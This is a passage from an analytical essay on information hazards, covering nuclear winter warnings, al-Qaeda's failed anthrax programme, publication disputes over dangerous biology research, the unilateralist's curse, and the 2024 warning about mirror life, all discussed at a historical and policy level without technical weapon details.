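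Even so, Gorbachev's memory of his motives, fourteen years after he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, does not prove what caused the proposal. He also had a failing economy and an expensive arms race to think about, and "a stimulus" is not the same as the deciding reason. Evidence from the time is thin. According to The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, American intelligence analysts then knew what Soviet leaders said in public about nuclear winter but not what they privately believed. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2026), who knew some of the people involved, credits Gorbachev, Reagan's response, and mass protest in Europe and America, but doesn't mention nuclear winter.

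The warning most likely gave Gorbachev one more argument for cuts he wanted anyway. Protesters had other reasons too, and most already believed that a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone. The two arsenals fell from about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018, a cut of 87%. If the warning was responsible for even a few per cent of that cut, the campaign was well worth running, but nobody has found a way to measure how much it contributed.

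### The Kuwaiti oil fires

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, fires began in Kuwait's oil fields. On 22 January, on ABC's *Nightline*, Sagan forecast effects "very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which gave Europe and North America a "year without a summer". He said massive crop failures seemed to be "in the cards", especially for South Asia. He mainly feared that smoke would cool the Tibetan plateau and so stop the monsoon rains, on which hundreds of millions of people depended.

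The monsoon came, and the severe cooling stayed local. Zimmer (1992), a science journalist, reported that most of the smoke rose only about three kilometres, far below the stratosphere. Temperatures in Kuwait were at times about 11°C below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. Firefighters put out the last of about 650 fires in November, much sooner than the three years some had predicted.

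The forecast failed partly because the soot as a whole was about half as dark as scientists had expected, so it absorbed less heat. Smoke from some wells was white, perhaps because it contained water vapour or salt, and this made the overall mix paler. The particles also mixed with water instead of repelling it, so rain probably removed them faster. Turco's group had based its figures for smoke and self-lofting on small experimental fires, and researchers said afterwards that they would have to revise them. The failure seriously weakened the nuclear winter calculations because it cast doubt on two steps that scientists could almost never test.

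The Kuwaiti oil fires tested only part of the theory. They produced less than 1% of the smoke that scientists expected from a full-scale nuclear war, and they burned at desert oil wells rather than in cities, where the heat of a firestorm may lift smoke higher than the Kuwaiti plumes ever rose. The researchers who wanted to revise the figures still thought the basic theory would survive.

Other scientists had made more accurate predictions. Richard Small, at a research company in California, expected most of the smoke to stay at about the height it did. British and German teams correctly predicted local cooling and a normal monsoon. Viewers of *Nightline* could easily have concluded that climate science had failed, though the mistake was mainly made by Sagan and his closest colleagues. Turco blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out". That explains some of it, but a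 guest with two minutes still has time to say that other experts disagree. The mistake gave people who already doubted nuclear winter an argument against it.

### The science since the Cold War

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after 1991. Scouras and colleagues mainly blame the end of the Cold War, but also the impractical policies proposed and the mixing of science with politics. Research revived in 2007, when several of the original scientists and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan, with much smaller arsenals. Most studies since have found that even such a war could cool the whole planet, but a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found almost no effect on the climate.

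Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee reported in June 2025. The committee examined each link in the causal chain without running its own models, and proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed arsenals far larger than those that now exist, and that some had assumed countries would fire all their weapons, when firing about half was more likely. According to the summary of the committee's evidence in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), scientists largely agree that the world would cool substantially if enough soot reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there. The committee did not say which side was right. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results.

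Ross, a historian, thinks the disagreement depends on who employs the scientists. University scientists tend to find severe cooling and weapons laboratories tend to play it down, which suits institutions that would benefit from a more aggressive nuclear strategy. He also complains that the laboratories don't work with the university researchers. The pattern is suggestive, but Livermore's own 1983 study does not fit it, and a scientist's employer is not evidence of how high smoke rises. Better measurements could settle that question, but CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announced an October 2026 lecture by Toon, one of the 1983 scientists, described measurements of smoke from burning buildings as "non-existent". No federal agency had set up the research programme that the committee wanted.

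Researchers have also used new modelling to return to the question Crutzen and Birks started with, how nuclear war would affect the ozone layer. In *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, Le Page (2026) reports that Zhihong Zhuo, of the University of Quebec in Montreal, and her colleagues found that a war between those two countries could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

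The United Nations is preparing its first study of the subject since 1988. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a scientific panel. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. The panel's 21 members first met in September 2025 and are due to report in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the work in November as still under way. At the first meeting the panel's co-deputy chair, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. He has every reason to fear this, but his statement goes further than Ehrlich, Sagan and their colleagues did in 1983, when they wrote only that they could not exclude extinction, and he made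 it before the panel had done its research.

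## Bioterrorism warnings and al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

In the late 1990s American officials repeatedly told the public that terrorists could make germ weapons cheaply and easily. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague that statements like these had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to such weapons. This is the best-documented case of an attention hazard, but people often overstate what it proves, because al-Qaeda already wanted weapons that could kill many people, and its germ programme never killed anyone.

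### The American alarm

In March 1995 the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Investigators learned that the cult had also spent years trying to make germ weapons. The same year, United Nations inspectors confirmed that Iraq had run a secret biological weapons programme.

On 16 November 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on ABC television. He said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. The picture later appeared on the Department of Defense web page *Anthrax vaccine, Protecting the Force!*, which also described anthrax as the easiest biological agent to manufacture.

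Nine days after the broadcast, Cohen told reporters that chemical and biological weapons were "cheaper and easier to produce than nuclear weapons", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997). One reporter asked whether he had evidence that any particular group besides Aum was trying to develop them. Cohen said he believed some were, but had no information he could share. Another asked if an attack on an American city was inevitable, and Cohen answered that nothing was inevitable until it happened.

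He later dropped that caution. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) describes him insisting that an attack would come eventually. President Clinton said the thought kept him awake at night, and his officials' fears grew after he read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack on New York.

Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, found that the threat of bioterrorism had become received wisdom by the end of Clinton's presidency, despite informed dissent, some of it inside his administration. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, acknowledged in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999) that many people thought the government's plans exaggerated the danger. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) gives these critics some support, citing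 a count in which chemical and biological terrorism killed one person in the United States between 1900 and 2000.

### The message on the Kabul computer

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two computers for $1,100 to replace a smashed laptop. According to his account, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004), thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell, and Zawahiri had been the main user of one.

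The files included a message that Zawahiri had sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, passing on what he had learned from a book about germ and chemical weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because the enemy kept expressing concern that people could make them simply, from "easily available materials". He thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. He recommended looking for a specialist, and asked Atef to find someone who could get more books and articles from scientific journals.

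This was a private message between two men planning a weapons programme, so Zawahiri had no obvious reason to flatter or frighten anyone. That makes it better evidence than al-Qaeda's public statements, which its leaders wrote partly to scare people.

### The programme

Zawahiri and Atef began work in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Leitenberg reports that after several months Zawahiri described an early effort, apparently an attempt at a chemical weapon, as "wasted effort and money".

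Al-Qaeda's first specialist was Abdur Rauf, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research body. He used his professional standing to attend European conferences, or at least to get their papers, and to visit a laboratory, apparently in Britain. In letters to Zawahiri, he reported that he had failed to obtain a virulent strain of anthrax or the vaccines to protect staff. He also complained about money and in one letter asked for at least his air fare. He was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

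Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army with a bachelor's degree from a California university, took over the programme and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar. The American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Sufaat then tried to restart the programme in Indonesia and sought help from an associate's relative at a microbiology institute, but the man refused, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

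Analysts disagree about how far the programme got. Leitenberg concludes from declassified documents and reports of interrogations that al-Qaeda never had a virulent anthrax strain. In March 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence reported that the programme was more advanced than analysts had believed, and that al-Qaeda might have acquired several biological agents, though it questioned how reliable its information was. Harmouch (2025), who runs a security consultancy, writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that Rauf and Sufaat did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them.

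Leitenberg's reading fits the published evidence better. But Rauf's letters date from about two years before the programme ended, so they cannot show what Sufaat achieved in 2001. Aum's experience is another reason to doubt that he achieved much. The cult had plenty of money and several years, yet the only anthrax it obtained was a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine.

### Did the warnings give al-Qaeda the idea?

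Zawahiri didn't name the "enemy" whose concerns he had noticed. The Combating Terrorism Center says only that he may have meant Cohen. Leitenberg is more definite that Zawahiri meant the sugar-bag broadcast, but cites a personal communication. An earlier book by Leitenberg also reports that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan, but this is hardly independent support. The link to one Sunday morning broadcast may not matter much anyway, because Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had expressed its concerns "repeatedly", which fits several years of American statements better than a single appearance.

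George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, wrote instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum's attack in Tokyo. If so, the interest came from the attack itself, which would have been world news whatever American officials said about it. Both accounts could be true, since Cohen and others kept citing Tokyo as proof that terrorists could use such weapons.

There are also signs that al-Qaeda's interest began earlier. According to Harmouch, al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, which it left in 1996, more than a year before Cohen's broadcast. In 1998, after the broadcast but before Zawahiri's message, bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, so his statement doesn't rule out American influence. *Anthrax revisited*, a review of the history of anthrax as a weapon, mentions allegations that al-Qaeda tried to obtain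 anthrax in the mid-1990s. If they are true, either Zawahiri was wrong about his own organisation or he meant only himself and Atef by "we".

Al-Qaeda probably wanted weapons of mass destruction for its own reasons, and the American warnings made germs look like an easy option. Lewis and colleagues state as fact that American concern prompted the programme, but the evidence does not establish this. Judging by its budget, the programme does not seem to have become a high priority because of the warnings. If the report about Sudan is right, al-Qaeda had spent several hundred times as much on uranium.

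### The case against exaggeration

Leitenberg accepts that bioterrorism might one day become a serious problem, but he objects that officials made it sound easy. Cohen claimed that five pounds of anthrax would kill half of Washington, whereas Leitenberg says a release more than twenty times as large might kill anywhere from nobody to 95,000 people. Officials expected terrorists to solve in a garage problems that well-funded state programmes had struggled with for years. Leitenberg concludes that persistent exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest.

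Zawahiri's message supports the part of this argument about ease. He remembered from the enemy's statements that the weapons were simple to make, which is the point the officials had got most wrong. An accurate warning would have stressed how often experts had failed, and would have been less tempting. But one message from one group is not much evidence for a "single greatest factor". Aum, the other terrorist group that tried seriously to make germ weapons, started doing so in 1990, years before the American alarm.

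The exaggeration may even have done some good by drawing al-Qaeda into a project it couldn't complete. But nobody could have counted on that in 1997, and a group with better scientists might have noticed the same warnings.

The alarm did other harm. Leitenberg blames officials and the media for a wave of anthrax hoaxes after 1996. Hoaxes were probably the easiest way for the warnings to inspire imitators, because a hoaxer needs no laboratory, only a public that is already afraid. The warnings also led some defenders to prepare for the wrong kind of attack. The director of the World Trade Center said that security experts had told him to expect a chemical or biological attack, and he bought protective suits and training for his staff before the airliner attacks of September 2001.

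Some defenders of the officials admit the exaggeration but argue that governments would not have paid for protection without it. The warnings did lead to some protection. The Pentagon set out to train police, firefighters and other emergency workers in 120 cities, and in 1998 Clinton launched the first national programme of defence against biological weapons. Spending on biodefence rose from roughly $150 million a year in 1996–97 to $414 million in 2001. These measures did not stop al-Qaeda's programme, which ended because of the invasion of Afghanistan that followed the hijackings of 11 September 2001. The new defences had their first real test that autumn, when letters containing anthrax were sent through the US mail.

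### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The notes included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great" (Common Dreams, 2008), and many people assumed that al-Qaeda or Iraq was responsible.

The preparations of the late 1990s helped. In 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a network of laboratories to recognise likely germ weapons, and a Florida laboratory in that network identified the first case within days. The government had also begun to stockpile medicines, which it used to treat people who might have breathed in spores. By 28 October more than 10,000 people in the Washington area were taking the antibiotic Cipro (CNN, 2001), but nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have become ill.

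Years of warnings about clouds of germs over cities had done little to prepare officials for an attack by post. They gave antibiotics to Senate staff as soon as an aide opened one of the letters, but they didn't expect sealed envelopes to leak, so they kept the sorting office that had handled the letter open for several more days. Two of its workers died.

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters. He had died that July, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory evidence. It found that the genetic tests were consistent with a link between the letters and a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove one, and that the scientific evidence alone could not establish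 where the anthrax came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

If the FBI was right, the attacker did not learn about anthrax from a public warning, because he had worked with it for decades. Public alarm about bioterrorism may still have given him a motive. Investigators suggested that he hoped to rescue a troubled vaccine programme, and a frightened country would want the vaccine more. He is dead, so his motive remains a guess. But warnings about outside attackers tend to miss this kind of risk, which comes from people who work in biodefence and know how to carry out an attack.

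The letters did far more than the warnings to expand that defence. By Leitenberg's figures, federal spending on it reached about $7.5 billion in 2005, some 18 times the 2001 level. The number of federal grants for research on six of the bacteria that officials most feared as weapons rose from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 in 2001–04. The research may have produced better treatments, but it also meant many more people were working with dangerous germs. CTC Sentinel (2026) attributes the 2003 American invasion of Iraq partly to the Bush administration's preoccupation with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction, though terrorists after 2001 managed only crude experiments.

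### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

Japan, which was far more capable than al-Qaeda, is said to have taken up germ weapons because other countries had renounced them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not research on them or their manufacture. Historians usually trace Japan's interest to Shiro Ishii, an army doctor who is supposed to have reasoned that germ weapons must be worth having if countries had seen a need to ban them. He toured foreign laboratories and lobbied his superiors for a programme. In the 1930s he took charge of what became Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria. Its experiments killed thousands of prisoners, and Japanese forces spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians.

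The protocol's influence is less certain than Lewis and colleagues make it. German agents had infected Allied horses and mules during the First World War, so an army doctor could have got the idea without the protocol. Ishii also wanted money and rank, and the foreign ban helped him argue for a programme he may have wanted anyway. Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970.

If the story is even partly true, drawing attention to germ weapons did far more harm in Japan than in Afghanistan, because Ishii had an army's money, trained staff and a supply of prisoners. The story also shows a limit to Leitenberg's remedy. The diplomats in Geneva had only agreed in public that germ weapons were worth banning, without exaggerating how easy they were to make, so a more accurate treaty would have given Ishii the same idea.

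## Publishing dangerous biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

An official can warn about anthrax without describing the science, but a biologist who has just made a virus deadlier has little else to warn about, so the warning largely consists of the hazardous information. Since the 1970s, biologists in this position have tried pausing their work, publishing in full and holding back details. Most recently, 38 scientists warned about mirror life, which nobody has yet made.

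### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford considered using a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. The virus caused tumours in small animals and made human cells in a dish look cancerous. *Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, describes how one of Berg's graduate students mentioned the plan to other students, and a biologist named Pollack then challenged Berg about it. Berg's group had not fully thought through the danger until then, and the problem might not have come up in a more secretive laboratory.

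In 1974 Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they could assess the risks. The next year they met at Asilomar, California, and decided that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines. Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, thought the restrictions unnecessary. The guidelines influenced American rules on recombinant DNA and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East.

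The feared epidemics never came, and recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than its inventors had thought possible. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to pause, but not that the pause prevented anything. It was also an easy case for openness, because people were worried about accidents, few laboratories could do the work, and explaining the danger gave attackers nothing they could use.

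### Mousepox

In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control the mouse population published a study in which they added a gene that affects the immune system to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which raised the fear that someone might alter smallpox in the same way and defeat the vaccine.

As Lewis and colleagues recount, some critics thought the paper should not have been published. The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without expecting the result. Other scientists at the same institution said that anyone could have predicted the outcome, so nobody should have tried the experiment. If the outcome was that predictable, a skilled attacker would have learned little from the paper. Some biodefence experts welcomed it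 because it suggested that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

No one has attacked with an altered smallpox virus since then, but the virus is so hard to get that this is little evidence about whether publishing was the right decision. Lewis and colleagues think disclosure needed a strong justification in this case because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation.

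### Bird flu

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, with laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 454 deaths among 860 people with confirmed H5N1, or about 53%. Doctors probably miss many mild cases, so the true rate is lower, but the 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5%.

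The US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers in full, and the Dutch government tried to restrict them with export controls. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work while officials from both countries, the WHO and scientific societies held many meetings. Both papers were still published in 2012. The pause later mostly ended, and new policies required officials to vet some proposals before funding them.

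Opponents said the scientists had created the risk they claimed to be studying, and that publishing the viruses' genetic sequences would make an attacker's job much easier. Supporters answered that the mutations already existed in wild strains, though not all in the same one, so health officials needed to know which to watch for. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a choice between two adversaries, since openness helps people who would misuse the virus, while secrecy helps the natural virus by keeping useful knowledge from those who monitor it.

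Trying to restrict the two technical papers probably drew more attention to their results than publication alone would have. The papers set off an international dispute over whether scientists had made a pandemic virus, and anyone following it learned which experiments the experts feared. The board also intervened only after Fouchier had described his work at a conference. The publicity did at least lead to a review of proposals before experiments begin, when a decision to hold back is most likely to work.

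### Botulinum toxin "type H"

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked the journal's editors to let them withhold the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors agreed because no antitoxin for the new type had yet been developed.

This left very few laboratories able to work on a treatment or check the claim, though it looked responsible. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it, a result the same journal published in 2016. The original alarm was wrong on the point that mattered most to doctors, and secrecy probably delayed the correction. In a commentary, the microbiologist Paul Keim wrote that scientists have a duty to let others work on countermeasures,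 and that it is unethical to hold back competitors for professional or commercial reasons.

The worst case was also much milder than with smallpox or influenza. Lewis and colleagues point out that state weapons programmes struggled to spread even very lethal toxins over large areas, so type H might have become a new terror weapon but would hardly have caused a global catastrophe. They think the benefits of at least limited disclosure outweighed the risks.

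### Deciding what to publish

Lewis and colleagues draw general advice from these cases. Besides asking how capable the likely attackers are and whether they would find the idea anyway, scientists should consider what else an attacker lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a puzzle, in which one piece matters little while many others are missing, and the piece hardest to discover matters most. Information can also substitute for money or skill that an attacker doesn't have, and it can become more dangerous with time. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists put online before anyone had the technology to build a virus from its sequence.

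When scientists can't tell how hazardous a finding is, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution, because underestimating the danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. In the botulinum case, though, the scientists' caution kept others from resolving the uncertainty that had prompted it. Lewis and colleagues partly allow for this by adding that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable.

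Finally, they advise releasing a finding in whatever way most helps defenders relative to attackers. Scientists can check who receives sensitive data, much as software researchers tell a program's makers about a flaw before anyone else. They can also write for specialists, avoid pointing out how someone might misuse a result, and leave out the practical know-how that rarely appears in papers anyway. These measures might stop an amateur, though not a determined state.

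All this advice assumes that one person decides. Often several laboratories hold the same information, and any of them can release it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories have each found the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each considers the question honestly and has a 90% chance of getting it right. The secret survives only if all ten do:

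**chance that someone publishes = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%**

With one laboratory the chance would be 10%. The laboratory most optimistic about publishing decides the outcome, even though nobody in the example is reckless. If all ten agreed to follow the majority, a mistaken publication would require at least six to be wrong at once, which would happen in about one in 7,000 cases. Real scientists have similar training and read the same journals, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and voting would help less than in the example.

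Joliot's refusal to join Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939 is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, because one team was enough to defeat the plan. The curse also applies to actions other than publishing. Crawford and colleagues describe how New Zealand's government refused in 1997 to approve a virus that kills rabbits, but farmers apparently smuggled it in and released it.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others would decide, even if they can't ask. A scientist who follows that advice will sometimes stay silent because the others would, even though the others are wrong. Asking them is better, but it reveals the secret to more people.

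RAND, an American research institute, has tried to turn such advice into a procedure for its own biosecurity projects. Under its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), researchers answer a few questions before a project is approved, and most projects should pass this step quickly. They answer a second set within eight weeks of starting and repeat both sets at the end. They score the probability and the impact of misuse from one to five, and a grid combines the two scores into a risk level. A low-risk project goes ahead freely, a riskier one may have to leave out methods or data, and one with extreme risk may have to stop. An independent group reviews the scores.

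Asking the questions early could avoid a dispute like the one over H5N1, and independent review makes it harder for one optimist to decide alone. But the scores in the grid are still guesses, and the procedure binds only organisations that adopt it, so it does not restrain the other nine laboratories.

### What mirror life is

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every such molecule at once, but scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory.

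On its own, a mirror bacterium would work like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on, but its contact with other living things would cause trouble. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would fit about as well as a left glove fits a right hand. A person's defences might therefore barely respond while the bacterium multiplied. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it, and most antibiotics would probably fail.

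In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues set out these dangers in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. They said they could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread through many ecosystems and fatally infected a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They didn't trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and other people could remove any safeguards built into the organism. New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat all the plants and animals at risk.

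They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed the dangers were not extraordinary, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They also wanted limits on a few of the steps toward making such organisms. They asked for no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, which could become longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

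### Almost three years of private talks

Scientists had warned about mirror life in *Science* as early as 1992, with little effect. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article by the journalist Stephen Ornes, describes a workshop in February 2019 at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They chose mirror bacteria. That year the foundation made two awards, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Chinese and European agencies supported related research.

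Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life. He grew more worried as he read, and because he wasn't an expert in all the relevant fields, he began calling people who were. In February 2022, Ornes reports, Esvelt explained his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled by what he heard.

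The group that eventually published included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists from nine countries. Most were sceptical at first. Some, including recipients of the 2019 money, had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Including them was a good way to deal with the unilateralist's curse, because the people with most to lose from a false alarm had time to find any mistake before the public heard the warning. The 299-page technical report came out with the *Science* article, so critics could examine the evidence immediately, which was not possible when Sagan announced nuclear winter in a Sunday supplement.

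### Why they went public

Adamala and colleagues did not explicitly argue for openness over secrecy, but their reasons are fairly easy to infer. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that well-meant research would probably create mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. They most needed to stop well-intentioned scientists and funders, who could hardly avoid a danger they hadn't heard of.

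The warning also revealed little that was new, since the idea had been in print for more than thirty years and public agencies had funded work on it. Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to make a mirror organism was at least a decade away, even with large investments. The case is close to the best one for disclosure under the tests that Lewis and colleagues propose, because many people can act on the warning and no attacker can use it soon.

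They also wanted any research on countermeasures to be open and international, to build trust. Secret work on mirror bacteria would look to other countries like a weapons programme. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for RAND in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, calling secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills are available in many countries.

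The geneticist George Church, one of the 38 authors, told *Harvard Magazine* that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start on mirror life from what scientists have published, Noema reports. That person would still be far from finishing, but the remark shows how authors can add a temptation to their warning when they talk to reporters. Some future official may conclude, as Ishii is said to have done about germ weapons, that anything so frightening must be worth having. The long delay before anyone could make mirror life reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

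### The objections

The biochemist Andrew Ellington doubted that mirror bacteria would survive well in nature and questioned raising the alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Adamala and colleagues had considered survival and thought the bacteria would find enough usable food in many environments, including inside animals. The claim about immunity is more open to question. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, notes that some sugars that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones occur naturally in both mirror-image forms, so immune systems may detect mirror bacteria better than the warning suggests.

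Researchers can test much of the warning about mirror life without building anything dangerous, by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has drawn up a list of research questions of this kind, with grants to support the work. Its first computer simulations suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. If the experiments showed a strong immune response, they would remove much of the case for alarm, and the scientists who issued the warning have said they would welcome such evidence.

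Others object to who is giving the warning. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the Swiss foundation GESDA, reports that speakers at a Geneva discussion worried that public stories were going beyond the science. GESDA also noted that public funders had paid for the early research, whereas philanthropies concerned with existential risk have backed much of the recent effort to warn about it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the authors organise meetings, also requested the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). It is reasonable to watch the funding, because a funder can decide which questions people ask. But it is a weaker objection to the conclusion, since several of the authors gave up their own research goals to reach it.

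Drug developers worry that a ban aimed at organisms would extend to useful molecules. The sharpest dispute is over mirror ribosomes, which would be reversed versions of the structures that make proteins in cells. Some scientists think researchers shouldn't make them. Others say they would make drugs easier to produce and would never need to be put in a cell.

### What has happened since

Scientists responded quickly. In February 2025, at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it posed no severe risk. A report in *Science*, quoted in slides from the National Academies, said "no one argued" that the benefits outweighed the risks. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reported that Katarzyna Adamala, the warning's first author,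 said virtually everyone in the small community interested in building mirror cells had agreed not to. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, from July 2026, Ireland (2026) knew of no group trying to make a mirror organism and gave estimates of 10 to 30 years before anyone could.

Several American funders have refused to support such work. Britain's main public research funder took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* described catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible.

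Governments have mostly held meetings. British officials convened experts in January 2025, and the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) stated that its notes from the meeting were not policy. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments still had no policy response and that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the danger. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not at least declared a moratorium on research aimed directly at creating mirror life. Preparation in case prevention fails has barely begun, though in November Nield (2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror organisms in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

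The most important change of mind came before the public warning, when the scientists best placed to build a mirror bacterium gave up the goal during the private consultation. A private agreement among them might have held for some years. Publication extended the restraint to funders, students choosing a project and laboratories that Esvelt had never thought to call. Their restraint would matter in 2040, when the work may be much cheaper and today's experts may have retired.

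Voluntary restraint is still vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, since a single laboratory that trusts its own containment could create mirror life. Rival governments are harder to restrain. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China and to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. That advice would have been hard to follow with the atomic bomb, because a country could hope to deter an enemy by having its own. But a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first. A government that thought it could control the organism might disagree, so Kalra and colleagues also urge American officials to avoid statements that could make mirror life sound like a contest.

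## Disclosing flaws in software and encryption

Criminals attack software every day, so computer security researchers can measure how attackers respond when a flaw is disclosed, while biologists who publish a dangerous result have to guess because so few people have ever tried to build a biological weapon. The evidence from software suggests that disclosing a flaw brings more attacks, at least for a while, and also makes companies fix it sooner.

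### Who hears about a flaw first

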